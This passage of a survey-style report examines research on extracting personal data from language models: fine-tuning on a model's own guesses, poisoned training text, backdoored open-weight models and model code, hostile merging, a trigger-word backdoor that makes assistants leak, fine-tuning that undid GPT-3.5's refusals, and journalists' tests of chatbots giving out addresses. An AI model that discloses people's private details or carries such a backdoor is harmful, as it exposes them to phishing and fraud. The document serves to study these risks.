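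Chen and colleagues conclude that forgetting leaves much of the learned material in place and mainly disrupts the final step, which would explain why so few examples can undo it. But the score measures how a layer arranges a batch of inputs relative to one another, not whether any particular address could be read out of the layer. A model that had kept only its ability to recognise the pattern of a name followed by an address could also score highly.

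The GPT-2 analysis also seems to conflict with Eichin and colleagues, who find that the lower layers, nearest the input, are the most involved in both memorisation and forgetting. The findings may both be correct, since Eichin and colleagues studied different models and whole passages of pre-training text, and measured changes in error. Still, we can't safely conclude from the GPT-2 analysis that memorised addresses remain intact in the early layers.

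### Recovery from the model's own guesses

The attacker in that experiment has to know some genuine pairs from the training text. *Sleeping Secrets*, a study from October 2026, tests whether an attacker could do without them. The researchers ask the model for people's addresses, keep the 50 answers to which it assigns the highest probability, and fine-tune it on those without checking whether they are right.

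The experiment used 3,000 name-address pairs from the Enron emails, of which 100 were targets. It included six models from three families, ranging from roughly 0.1 billion to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of targets, out of 100, whose correct address appeared somewhere in the model's answer.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on its guesses, picked at random | After training on its most probable guesses | After training on 50 genuine pairs |
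|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 50.3 | 53.3 | no matching test |

Every model improved. The guesses worked almost as well as genuine pairs on two of the GPT-2 models, but genuine pairs worked far better on OPT and the smaller Qwen model. Picking the most probable guesses helped a lot on GPT-2 Medium and Large but hardly at all on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-1.7B.

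These models had forgotten much less than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, which gave almost no correct addresses before fine-tuning. Adding genuine examples to the prompt helped in the earlier study but made results worse here. With a single example, GPT-2 Medium's score fell from 42 to 22.

The study also offers a mathematical account of how training on one person's address can restore another's. Let $L_T$ be the model's average error on the hidden targets, and let $g_T$ be its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest. Let $g_S$ be the corresponding gradient for the fine-tuning examples. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights against $g_S$, and the error on the targets afterwards satisfies

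$$L_T(-\eta g_S) \le L_T(0) - \eta \langle g_T, g_S \rangle + \frac{\beta \eta^2}{2}\lVert g_S \rVert^2$$

Here $L_T(0)$ is the error before the step and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The middle term is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. A small enough step then reduces the error on the targets, even though the model never sees them during fine-tuning. For example, a step that strengthens a general tendency to answer a name with an email address might reduce the error on two people's addresses at once.

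The researchers measured this agreement in GPT-2 Medium on a scale from -1 to 1, using the true answers, which an attacker would not have. It was 0.03 for randomly chosen guesses, 0.63 for guesses chosen by an earlier version of the selection method, and 0.81 for genuine pairs. A lower error does not guarantee that the model will print the address, and the agreement could reflect a shared naming pattern as much as memory of individuals.

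### A matched model that never saw the targets

Naming patterns are a particular problem for this study because it derives most of its names from the addresses. The rise from 42 to 63 on GPT-2 Medium might only mean that fine-tuning made the model better at guessing.

To test this, the researchers trained another GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left out the 100 targets at every stage. This unexposed model gave 13 of the target addresses correctly. It cannot have memorised them, so the 13 measure how many a model can work out from the name and the pattern of other people's addresses. Of the 42 addresses that the exposed model gave before fine-tuning, perhaps 13 were guessable and the other 29 came from memory that the Wikipedia training had not suppressed.

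The researchers then took the weight changes that had raised the exposed model's score from 42 to 63 and applied them, unaltered, to the unexposed model. Its score stayed at 13 in all three repetitions. If the changes had encoded a better naming rule or the target addresses, the unexposed model should have improved too. The 21 extra addresses therefore seem to depend on the exposed model's earlier training on the targets.

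Such comparisons are rare because they are expensive. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that comparing a model with versions that never saw an item requires training extra models under tightly controlled conditions, which is impractical for a large commercial system.

One weakness of the control is that the weight changes came from fine-tuning the exposed model. Two separately trained models can differ enough that changes that work in one have little effect in the other. A stricter test would have repeated the whole procedure on the unexposed model, using that model's own guesses.

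Other results in *Sleeping Secrets* do support the view that the model was recovering addresses rather than getting better at guessing them, though. GPT-2 Medium still scored 63 when the researchers shuffled the names so that they no longer matched the guessed addresses, and mismatched pairs could hardly teach it how addresses are formed from names. With a question that named nobody, it scored 41, no better than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently had to train the model to answer a name with an address, but it mattered little whether the addresses were correct.

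The researchers also ran the procedure with the names of invented people who did not appear in the model's training. GPT-2 Medium reached 57.3 and GPT-2 Large 69.0, and none of the guesses contained a target's address. An attacker would therefore not need to know in advance whose addresses they wanted.

### Where recovery fails

Fine-tuning a model on its own guesses recovered almost nothing when the addresses had no connection with the names. In this version of the test, the researchers gave each fictitious person a random 12-character string as an address. GPT-2 Medium learned 95 of the 100 addresses but gave only 1 after the Wikipedia training. Fine-tuning it on its own guesses left the score at 1, and three rounds with an earlier version of the method raised it to 2.

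Excluding addresses at Enron's own domain had a similar effect. *Sleeping Secrets* reports that an earlier three-round version of the method raised the score from 27.0 to 77.7 on a set of 757 pairs whose names came from the message headers, but only from 46.0 to 46.7 on the 714 pairs with outside addresses. Each set had a separately trained model, so the comparison is only approximate. Genuine pairs did raise the score on outside addresses, to 80.7, so the model could evidently still improve. There was no unexposed model for this set, so it is unclear how much of that improvement was recovery.

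A later run on the 757 pairs shows that the method can also work by reinforcing addresses the model could already produce. GPT-2 Large went from 29 correct addresses to 84, but about half of the 50 guesses it was fine-tuned on were correct target addresses. The model had produced these before fine-tuning, when the researchers sampled several answers per person.

The method therefore seems to work best on addresses like dana.whitlock@corrowpumps.example, for which an attacker hardly needs a model, and worst on ones like dw1974k@corrowpumps.example.

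Explicit unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing chosen information, held up better than ordinary forgetting. The researchers applied one such method, negative preference optimisation, to GPT-2 Medium at two strengths. Fine-tuning on guesses then raised the score from 71.0 to 71.3 after the moderate treatment and left it at 32.0 after the strong one. Even after the strong treatment, the model still produced far more targets than the 13 that guesswork would explain. The researchers tested only one model and one method, and did not try fine-tuning on genuine pairs. *Sleeping Secrets* cites other work in which later fine-tuning reversed unlearning.

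All of this evidence comes from small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and most of it comes from a single set of emails. The method also requires the probability the model assigns to each answer, which is available for open-weight models but may not be for commercial services. Chen and colleagues found that the share of outside addresses recovered after fine-tuning rose with model size, from 1.42% on the smallest GPT-2 to 3.71% on the largest. In *Sleeping Secrets*, the two Qwen models, which are the newest and include the largest, gained less than GPT-2 Medium and Large. Neither study is a good basis for predicting what would happen with a model hundreds of times larger.

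### Fine-tuning on generated emails

Companies sometimes fine-tune models on text generated by another model, partly to avoid using real people's data. Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, tested whether this is safe. The largest Pythia model had been pre-trained on the Enron emails, so they gave it the openings of about 2,200 of those emails and had it generate the rest. Then they fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the output and prompted each for the email addresses in 1,000 Enron records.

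Successful extractions rose from 36 to 52 on the 410-million-parameter model, from 41 to 53 on the 1.4-billion model and from 48 to 58 on the 2.8-billion model. These are the highest scores across four prompt formats, and Akkus and colleagues chose the training settings that leaked most. They counted an answer as a success if it was at least 80% similar to the correct address. In their example, the model's answer is useless because it lacks the "13" in the real address.

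Further tests suggest that the models were learning to write plausible addresses as much as recalling real ones. Akkus and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, whose training data included no emails, and with a version of the Enron data that used made-up names and addresses. In both cases, scores mostly held steady or rose, by about 40% for some prompts. They take this as confirmation of the risk. But a model cannot recover addresses it has never seen, so these gains must come from the fine-tuning text, which contained more than 60,000 name-address pairs, enough to learn naming patterns. The larger model that generated the text may also have copied some real pairs from its training data. If so, fine-tuning on generated text can pass personal data from one model to another, which is a different danger from a model recovering data it seemed to have forgotten.

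In another experiment, Akkus and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on legal questions and answers that another model had written. They then tested four methods an outsider could use to tell which court opinions had been in Pythia's pre-training text. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The methods scored between 0.47 and 0.53 before fine-tuning, and between 0.73 and 0.87 afterwards in the most revealing settings. This effect is larger than the one on addresses, but it is of little direct use to a phisher, because he must already have a document to test whether the model trained on it.

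### Fine-tuning that makes an assistant careless

Fine-tuning can also expose personal data that was never in a model's weights. Many assistants can read their users' emails, calendars and files, and must judge what they may share and with whom. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that apparently harmless fine-tuning can weaken this judgement.

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote two sets of answers to the same 3,000 office requests. In one set, the assistant asks permission before using information from other emails or files. In the other, it uses whatever would help without asking. Both sets solve the tasks equally well, and neither contains an improper disclosure. The researchers fine-tuned six models on each set, five from OpenAI and one open-weight, and tested them on 493 unrelated situations in which a model has to choose whether to share somebody's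 details. Models trained on the answers that skip asking permission made the right choice 70.2% less often, on average, than before fine-tuning, while the drop was under 1.5% for models trained on the other set.

Ordinary training data had a smaller effect. On two OpenAI models, accuracy fell by 20% to 24% after fine-tuning on conversations about emotions, and by 17% to 19% after fine-tuning on customer support exchanges. Code that prints a program's internal values caused a similar drop, while school mathematics problems made almost no difference. These figures are probably a better guide to accidental harm than the 70%, because the examples in the main experiment taught the models to use personal information without asking.

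After the emotional and customer support training, the models' scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2% and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline, so a company that ran only the usual checks would not notice the problem. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that did the most damage, according to a measure of the model's internal activity, reduced the drop from 24.3% to 14.9% on one model and from 20.4% to 11.1% on the other.

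Goel and colleagues stress that this failure is different from recall. In the recall experiments, the information comes from the weights and dates from the time of training. Here the model can read the information in a file or an earlier conversation, and fails to identify who should have it. If Corrow Pumps gave such an assistant access to its mail and let it answer outsiders, somebody posing as a supplier might learn who approves Dana's payments and which invoices are due. That would be more useful for invoice fraud than an old email address. But the tests mostly asked models to choose between prepared options, so they do not show how often a working assistant would reveal such details.

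Goel and colleagues also produced the fault on purpose. They fine-tuned models to share details much more freely when a request began with a particular trigger word, and to behave normally otherwise. A supplier could pass off such a model as safe, because it would leak only when the word appeared.

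## Models altered to leak other people's data

A model with a hidden trigger, like the one Goel and colleagues built, exposes files it can read while it runs. An attacker can also prepare a model to memorise private records when someone else trains it, then query it to extract them. The attacker may control some of the training text, the model the victim fine-tunes, or a model the victim combines with their own. The victim supplies the private data and lets others query the finished model.

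### Planted training text

The attacker in Panda and colleagues' study could plant his few dozen sentences by publishing them on a web page that developers are likely to collect. After a company fine-tunes the model on documents that contain a secret, he prompts it with text similar to the passage before the secret, hoping it will continue with the secret. The researchers call this "neural phishing", although it involves no e-mail.

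In most tests the secret was an invented 12-digit number, standing in for something like a credit card number, that appeared twice among the Enron emails. The researchers counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits, and they trained at least 100 models for each result. A model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the number in about 10% of trials with 50 planted sentences unrelated to the secret, and in none without planted sentences.

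The attack succeeded more often when the attacker knew more about the text before the secret. The success rate reached about 40% when he knew only that the secret would follow a short biography, and about two-thirds when he knew the exact words before it. Panda and colleagues summarise their success rates as above 10% and at times as high as 50%. Larger models leaked more, and a secret that appeared twice was often more than twice as likely to leak as one that appeared once.

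The planted sentences had a lasting effect. When a model was trained on them a third of the way through pre-training, then on ordinary text for 10,000 steps before the secret appeared, it still leaked the secret in about 30% of trials. The secret faded sooner, and the leak rate fell to zero after 1,000 further training steps. That matters because the researchers assumed that the attacker could query the model after every training step, whereas a real attacker would have to wait until the company had finished training it.

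Most of the tests also involved only one secret. The model revealed it even more often when the researchers changed the name, job and address in the question, so an attacker would not need to know much about the person. But a company's files may hold thousands of account numbers, and a test with one secret cannot show whether the model would give a phisher the right number for each customer.

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, tested 100 invented secrets at once, including social security and credit card numbers, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their attacker knows the format of the private records and plants similar false ones. When the attacker could also change the training procedure, every model assigned a probability above one half to at least 99 of the 100 secrets, up from at most one before the attack. When the attacker could only contribute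 data, the researchers reported leakage of up to 86%. These rates are much higher than in the earlier study, but the attack needs many planted records for each secret, and the models went through the training data 20 times, which makes memorisation easier.

Some companies fine-tune on conversations that their users contribute, so any user can plant examples. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 50 examples to 5,040 genuine ones and tried to extract other users' questions. The share they recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 1.90% to 5.85% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The effect varied by model. With 100 planted examples, the share rose from 1.21% to 5.53% on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only from 1.19% to 1.28% on a smaller Qwen model.

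The data consisted of mathematics and programming questions, and the study counted a question as leaked even if the wording differed slightly. A phisher would need exact text, because one wrong digit makes an account number useless. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can increase leakage than that they can obtain usable personal details.

### Untrusted models that the victim fine-tunes

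An attacker who cannot access the training text can instead publish an altered model and wait for somebody to fine-tune it. Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on two open-weight models in *Forget to Flourish*. They altered the models, then fine-tuned them as a victim would, on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 records of personal details such as addresses, phone numbers and passwords. The attacker could query the fine-tuned model but not inspect its weights. The attacker supplied the first fifth of a record, and the attack counted as a success if the model reproduced the rest. The table gives the number of successes out of 500 records.

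| Model and fine-tuning method | Ordinary model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, all weights | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, all weights | 42 | 103 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, QLoRA | 0 | 0 |

LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. QLoRA does the same on a compressed model. A company that used either method to save money would also have avoided nearly all of this leakage. Repeating records in the fine-tuning data increased it. The prepared Llama model completed 245 of the 500 records when each appeared five times, and 430 when each appeared 15 times. A customer whose details are repeated in every invoice would therefore be at much greater risk than one whose details appear only once.

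This attack is demanding because the attacker must already know how the target records begin. He uses those openings to prepare the model before he publishes it.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to repeat users' questions from the training data when given a special instruction. After the victim fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 new examples, the instruction made it repeat the new questions instead of the old ones. In the most successful realistic test, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the new questions exactly, or 94.9% if he knew the first word of every question. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones in the same family.

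The questions covered general and financial topics, not contact details. Furukawa and Oprea later tested the method on mathematics and programming data with much less success, recovering between 0.2% and 4.5% of the questions. In half of their eight tests, the prepared model leaked less than an ordinary one. Harder questions and fewer extraction attempts may partly explain the difference, although Zhang and colleagues report that their method also works on mathematics problems.

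*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on secrets that look like random characters, such as access keys, and recovered none of them. The paper's own attack recovered over 98%, character for character, in the main tests. The victim downloads and runs code along with the model, and this code makes the model memorise secrets during fine-tuning. The attacker later obtains them by asking the model questions. Training on an offline computer does not prevent this, because the attacker gets the secrets from the finished model's answers.

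Downloading an untrusted model seems far more dangerous for data such as phone and account numbers when the model comes with code than when it consists of weights alone. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, require users to run code supplied with the model.

Untrusted models also threaten organisations that train a model together. In federated fine-tuning, each organisation trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a hidden component in the shared model that let an attacker recover 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning examples. Recovered text counted if its meaning was similar to the original, so these figures don't measure how many names or numbers were correct.

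### Merging with a stranger's model

People can also combine models without any further training. Suppose that one developer fine-tunes an open-weight model for medicine and another fine-tunes the same model for mathematics. Subtracting the original weights from each version leaves the changes that its fine-tuning made. Adding a portion of both sets of changes to the original weights produces a single model with both skills:

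$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of one fine-tuned version, and $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that version's change to include. Merging is popular because it takes little computing power and does not require the other developer's training data.

In *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, the victim fine-tunes a model on private text and merges it with a downloaded specialist model, such as one for mathematics. The attacker has trained the specialist model to fill in personal details missing from a passage, and the merged model inherits this behaviour. The attacker then gives the merged model passages from the victim's data with the details removed. The table gives the percentage of details that four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters restored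 correctly in the Enron emails.

| Victim's model | Before merging, attacker's request | Before merging, best other method | After merging, attacker's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4 | 11.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.3 | 12.2 | 23.4 |

The attacker's request worked 6 to 18 times as well after merging. But giving the unmerged model the text before missing details already recovered 11% to 20% of those details, so the gain over this simpler method was about 9 to 12 percentage points. The gain was at most about 4 points on court judgments and under 2 on a third dataset.

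Even this gain may not all come from the victim's data. The researchers split each dataset evenly between victim and attacker, so the attacker trained his model on half of the same email collection. The same people and places recur in both halves, so the attacker's model might have filled in some of the blanks without being merged. The researchers did not report a score for that model alone. Places were the easiest details to restore in the emails and judgments, while the easiest in the third dataset was gender, which a guess has a good chance of getting right.

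The researchers also disguised the prepared models as genuine specialist models. The disguised versions added about as much skill in mathematics, medicine or programming as genuine ones, so a user who tested only for that skill would probably not notice anything wrong. No one seems to have independently tested the privacy result yet. *RogueMerge* (2026) examines hostile merging on more than 170 merged models, but the four threats it covers do not include leaks of personal training data.

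### How realistic the attacks are

All these attacks depend on a company fine-tuning a model on private records without removing the sensitive details. Regulators have found cases of this. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 South Korean investigation that found the chatbot company ScatterLab had used private chats containing names, phone numbers and addresses. A later South Korean inspection found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. In 2026, Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

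The attacker also needs a way into the training process. He can publish a web page, but he cannot make a developer collect it or make a particular company choose the resulting model. Panda and colleagues fed their sentences to a partly trained model in a concentrated burst, which is easier than influencing a full pre-training run from a few web pages. Contributing to fine-tuning data is more plausible where a company trains on its users' conversations. An employee could also contribute, but may already be able to read much of the data. Changing the training procedure, as the most successful version of Al Mamun and colleagues' attack does, usually requires an insider. The exception is federated training, where each member runs its own part.

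Getting somebody to use an untrusted model looks easier. Any registered user can upload one to Hugging Face, and the platform's checks are limited. A company can avoid most of this risk by downloading models directly from a developer it trusts. The attacker has little control over who uses the model, so the method works better for a criminal who will accept any company's data than for one who wants to reach Dana Whitlock at Corrow Pumps.

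He must then find the finished model and query it. Developers often name the model they started from, which helps him find it. He could query a customer service chatbot on a public website, but he would need an employee's login to use an internal assistant, and with that login he might be able to read the company's mail directly. Extraction can also take many queries. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers for each opening word they tried, so even 50 words meant 100,000 answers, which an attentive operator might notice.

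The most plausible victim is therefore a company that fine-tunes a little-known model on customer messages and puts the result on its website. The studies demonstrate the attacks in experiments, and none describes a real company that lost data this way.

### What a phisher could do with private records

A phisher can use public contact data to reach Dana. He could learn from Corrow's own mail what she expects to receive, such as an invoice from a particular supplier for a particular amount. A message that quoted those details, or a customer's account number and last order, would seem to come from somebody with legitimate access to them. Customers' questions to a support service could be just as useful, since a phisher could pose as the person following up on a complaint. A criminal may be able to use card numbers and passwords, however, without sending a message at all.

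The experiments give only a rough idea of how often an attacker would obtain customer details. The records in Rashid and colleagues' study are the closest to a customer file, and the prepared Llama model completed about 6% of those that appeared once. The attacker would also have to tell real details from invented ones. Card numbers include a check digit that exposes most errors, but invoice amounts and order histories don't, and a message that quoted the wrong ones could make the recipient suspicious.

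## Tests and reports on commercial models

The attacks with altered models have so far taken place only in experiments, but ordinary commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini have given strangers real people's phone numbers and addresses. The source of those details is much harder to establish.

### What an outsider can check

OpenAI and Google keep their training text secret, so answers from ChatGPT or Gemini can't be checked against it. Outsiders can usually find out whether an address is correct, for instance by asking its owner, but seldom whether the model had memorised it. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may never have seen the address, or may have memorised it and still produced a different one.

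Most methods for detecting whether a model trained on a text need information beyond the model's answers, such as the probability it assigned to each token. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) try to detect this from the answers alone. They found that only a few tokens in a text help much in telling whether a model trained on it. Their method concentrates on those tokens and needs about a third as many queries as one that samples the text evenly. They also tested it on closed commercial models to see how much overlap with training text it can reveal. The method may be less useful for contact data, because an email address has only a few tokens and the tester must already have the text they want to check.

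A model can also get part of an answer right without any information about the person. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the example of pairing a New Jersey phone number with somebody's email address at Rutgers, which requires only the information that the university is in that state. GPT-4 did this reliably and could explain the reasoning.

The source of an answer also matters to the people it describes. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) argues that a developer has to know which facts about a person a model has memorised before it makes sense to try removing them. Models may also invent details when they have little information. If a model invented somebody's phone number, deleting that person's records from the training text would not help.

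There is good evidence that at least one commercial model memorised contact details. In 2023, 404 Media reported that Nasr and colleagues had made a public version of ChatGPT reproduce long passages from the web word for word, and that its output included a chief executive's email signature with a mobile number and email address. Long word-for-word passages are much stronger evidence of memorisation than a single email address, because a model is very unlikely to produce them by guessing.

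### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Chen and colleagues tested their fine-tuning attack on two commercial services in 2023, soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. They trained the model on ten real name-address pairs from the Enron emails, then asked it for 1,000 other addresses, of which it gave 699 correctly.

They also used Microsoft's Azure service to fine-tune the smallest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The service required at least 100 examples. After training on 100 pairs, the model gave no correct addresses.

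For comparison, they questioned the original models using prompts designed to get around refusals, both with and without five example pairs. They repeated all these tests with people mentioned in Wikipedia articles, asking where each person lived. The table gives averages over three attempts at each question.

| Model and method | Enron: gave some address | Enron: gave the correct address | Wikipedia: gave the correct place |
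|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 10 pairs | 100% | 69.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 pairs | 100% | 65.8% | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 83.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5, prompt with five pairs | 99.2% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 100 pairs | 98.2% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompt only | 89.9% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompt with five pairs | 100% | 0% | 0.8% |

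An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a little fine-tuning can undo refusal training. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to decline requests for private data, but after fine-tuning on ten examples, it answered every request. Prompts could also get the model to answer, although OpenAI had already blocked most of the eight kinds that the researchers tried. They reported their findings to both companies, and OpenAI acknowledged the results for GPT-3.5.

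The results for Llama 2 probably reflect its training text. Its developers tried to exclude websites known to hold much personal information about private individuals, and Chen and colleagues infer that the Enron emails were excluded too. If so, fine-tuning had no memorised addresses to recover. Chen and colleagues chose the emails because earlier research indicated that GPT-3.5 had been trained on them, but this is not certain because OpenAI has not published a list of its sources.

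### Had GPT-3.5 memorised the addresses?

The ten examples may have shown GPT-3.5 how Enron formed its addresses. Chen and colleagues accounted for this with GPT-2 by testing non-Enron addresses separately, and the scores were far lower. They report no such test for GPT-3.5, so its 69.9% score may include many addresses it inferred from people's names.

However, guesswork may not explain the whole result. About two-thirds of the addresses in the GPT-2 test belonged to Enron's own domain. If the GPT-3.5 test had the same mix, about 675 of its 1,000 addresses were company addresses. Even if the model guessed all of those correctly, it needed at least a couple of dozen correct answers from outside the company to reach 699. It probably needed more, since no naming rule works for everyone. But Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the 1,000 were company addresses. If the share was higher than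 in the GPT-2 test, guessing could account for more of the result.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gave no correct addresses, even with five genuine pairs in the prompt. The much weaker GPT-2 Large got 18% right in the equivalent test. Most of GPT-3.5's addresses were not even at Enron's domain, although a model that could write fluent essays should have been able to copy a naming pattern from five examples. Its refusal training may still have led it to make up harmless addresses instead of attempting correct ones. If so, some of the rise from 0% to 69.9% came from the model starting to attempt correct answers.

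Llama 2 probably never trained on the emails, but it provides only an inconclusive comparison with GPT-3.5. It guessed none of the addresses, though it should have guessed a fair number if fine-tuning had taught it Enron's naming pattern. The pattern may be harder to learn from examples than it appears, which would make memory a better explanation for GPT-3.5's success. Or fine-tuning may have worked less well on Llama 2, a small model on a different service with its own training settings. Chen and colleagues do not describe Llama 2's wrong answers, which might have shown which explanation is right.

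The Wikipedia results are less useful for judging the risk of phishing. The places came from public articles, and a model can often guess a country from a name. Fine-tuning also taught the model what kind of place to give. Until it learns to name countries, a model gets no credit for answering "Paris" when the expected answer is "France".

A better experiment would have included people absent from the training text. The researchers could have taken a company whose staff addresses had never been online, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten of them and asked for the rest. If the model had also got 70% of those right, the Enron result would have been no evidence of memorisation. With little extra effort, they could also have run a simple pattern-copying program, like the one Huang and colleagues used, on the same 1,000 names.

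### The addresses of *New York Times* employees

Rui Zhu, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3.5 test, was a doctoral student at Indiana University Bloomington. In November 2023 he used addresses obtained from the model to contact people, including staff at *The New York Times*, which reported on the experiment the following month. He obtained the addresses of more than 30 employees, according to *Researchers claim they found personal information using AI*, a notice from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Business Today's *Email used to log in for ChatGPT at potential risk* (2023) reports that the model gave correct work addresses for 80% of the employees tested.

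Zhu fine-tuned the model through OpenAI's service for developers, and it then answered requests that ChatGPT would normally decline. This test was more realistic than the Enron one because people still used the addresses. It showed that an attacker could get working addresses for named people at a real organisation.

The 80% figure is much weaker evidence that GPT-3.5 had memorised those addresses. The model could have derived most of them from the newspaper's usual address format. Many journalists also publish their addresses so that readers can contact them. Some of these may well have been in GPT-3.5's training data, but an attacker could find them just as easily without the model. The figure would be more informative alongside the score of a program that applied the newspaper's usual format to the same names.

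According to Business Today, OpenAI responded by stressing its commitment to safety and its opposition to requests for private data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published earlier that year, describes how OpenAI trained its models to reject such requests, removed personal information from the training text where feasible, and monitored users' attempts to obtain it. The first of these precautions failed in Zhu's test. Outsiders cannot judge how well the second worked because they cannot see the training text. OpenAI could have searched that text for the employees' addresses to find out whether GPT-3.5 could have memorised them.

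### Assistants that look people up

GPT-3.5 answered Zhu's questions from its weights, whereas many assistants in 2026 could also search the web. There appears to be no published systematic test of the commercial models current in late 2026. The evidence from that year is mostly informal trials and reports from people who received misdirected calls.

In December 2025, the technology site Futurism published a test of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an article for the US privacy group EPIC, reports that Futurism's journalists asked Grok about 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for another four.

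Those addresses almost certainly came mostly from the web. Screenshots show that the answers cited a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people, as the source of at least some of the home addresses. The addresses were also current, which suggests a search. An attacker who used Grok this way would have got a data broker's records in a more convenient form.

In January 2026, Sherman asked four other assistants a simpler question, whether they could provide someone's home address. Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all declined. But the request named nobody, so the answers show how the assistants described their own rules. They might have responded differently to a name and a town.

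After the refusals, Sherman asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find a home address. Gemini named several websites that sell or publish such information. ChatGPT described the kinds of places to look, including property records, court filings and data brokers, and named ten brokers when he asked for them. Both added warnings about harassment and privacy. Sherman acknowledges that a search engine would have led him to the same sites, so the assistants mainly saved him some effort.

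In May 2026, Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked five assistants for his own details, so he knew which answers were right (*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, 2026).

ChatGPT gave a phone number that Novak had used for many years before moving to Australia, warning that it might no longer be active. It also gave a former home address. Both details appeared in a PDF of a freedom of information request he sent to a US government agency in 2016, and Novak believes ChatGPT found them there. It most likely did so through a web search, because models mostly memorise details that appear many times in their training text, and this document was obscure. Web search gives an assistant access to newer information, but it can just as easily return old pages, and these details were years out of date.

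When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles, so a phisher who relied on it would have contacted the wrong man.

The other assistants all withheld his private number. Grok refused even when he said it was a matter of life and death, and Claude refused after he claimed to have had the number before and forgotten it. They differed more on his other contact details. Perplexity gave his username on the messaging service Signal. Gemini suggested two email addresses that he had published himself, and correctly identified him as the owner of a phone number he gives out freely. The other four would not identify the owner of that number.

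A phisher would often need only an email address. An assistant that protects phone numbers but supplies published email addresses may be following a sensible privacy rule, but it will still help with the most important step in an email attack. Novak is also unusually easy to find, so his trial is weak evidence about somebody like Dana, whose address may appear on one page of her employer's website.

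Grok may have become more careful between December 2025 and May 2026, but one refusal to one journalist is not enough to establish this. The requests also differed, since Futurism asked for home addresses and Novak asked for a phone number.

### Wrong numbers that belong to real people

Novak ran his trial after *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Eileen Guo on 13 May 2026 about chatbots giving out real phone numbers. Novak recounts that Guo had spoken to people who were getting many misdirected calls. One was a software developer in Israel, who began to get customer service enquiries because Gemini was giving out his number.

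The article also covered research at the University of Washington into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab, names the researchers as Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, and describes the work as ongoing.

Novak writes that people generally assume the numbers come from training data. This is possible, but the Israeli case could have happened even if the developer's number wasn't in the training data. Gemini presented the number as belonging to a business, so it either connected a real number with the wrong owner or made up a number that happened to be his.

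A case from Spain shows how hard it is to decide between these explanations. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, reports on Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer who did not want his surname published. In August 2026 a woman messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. When he explained that he had nothing to do with the pharmacy, she apologised and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's.

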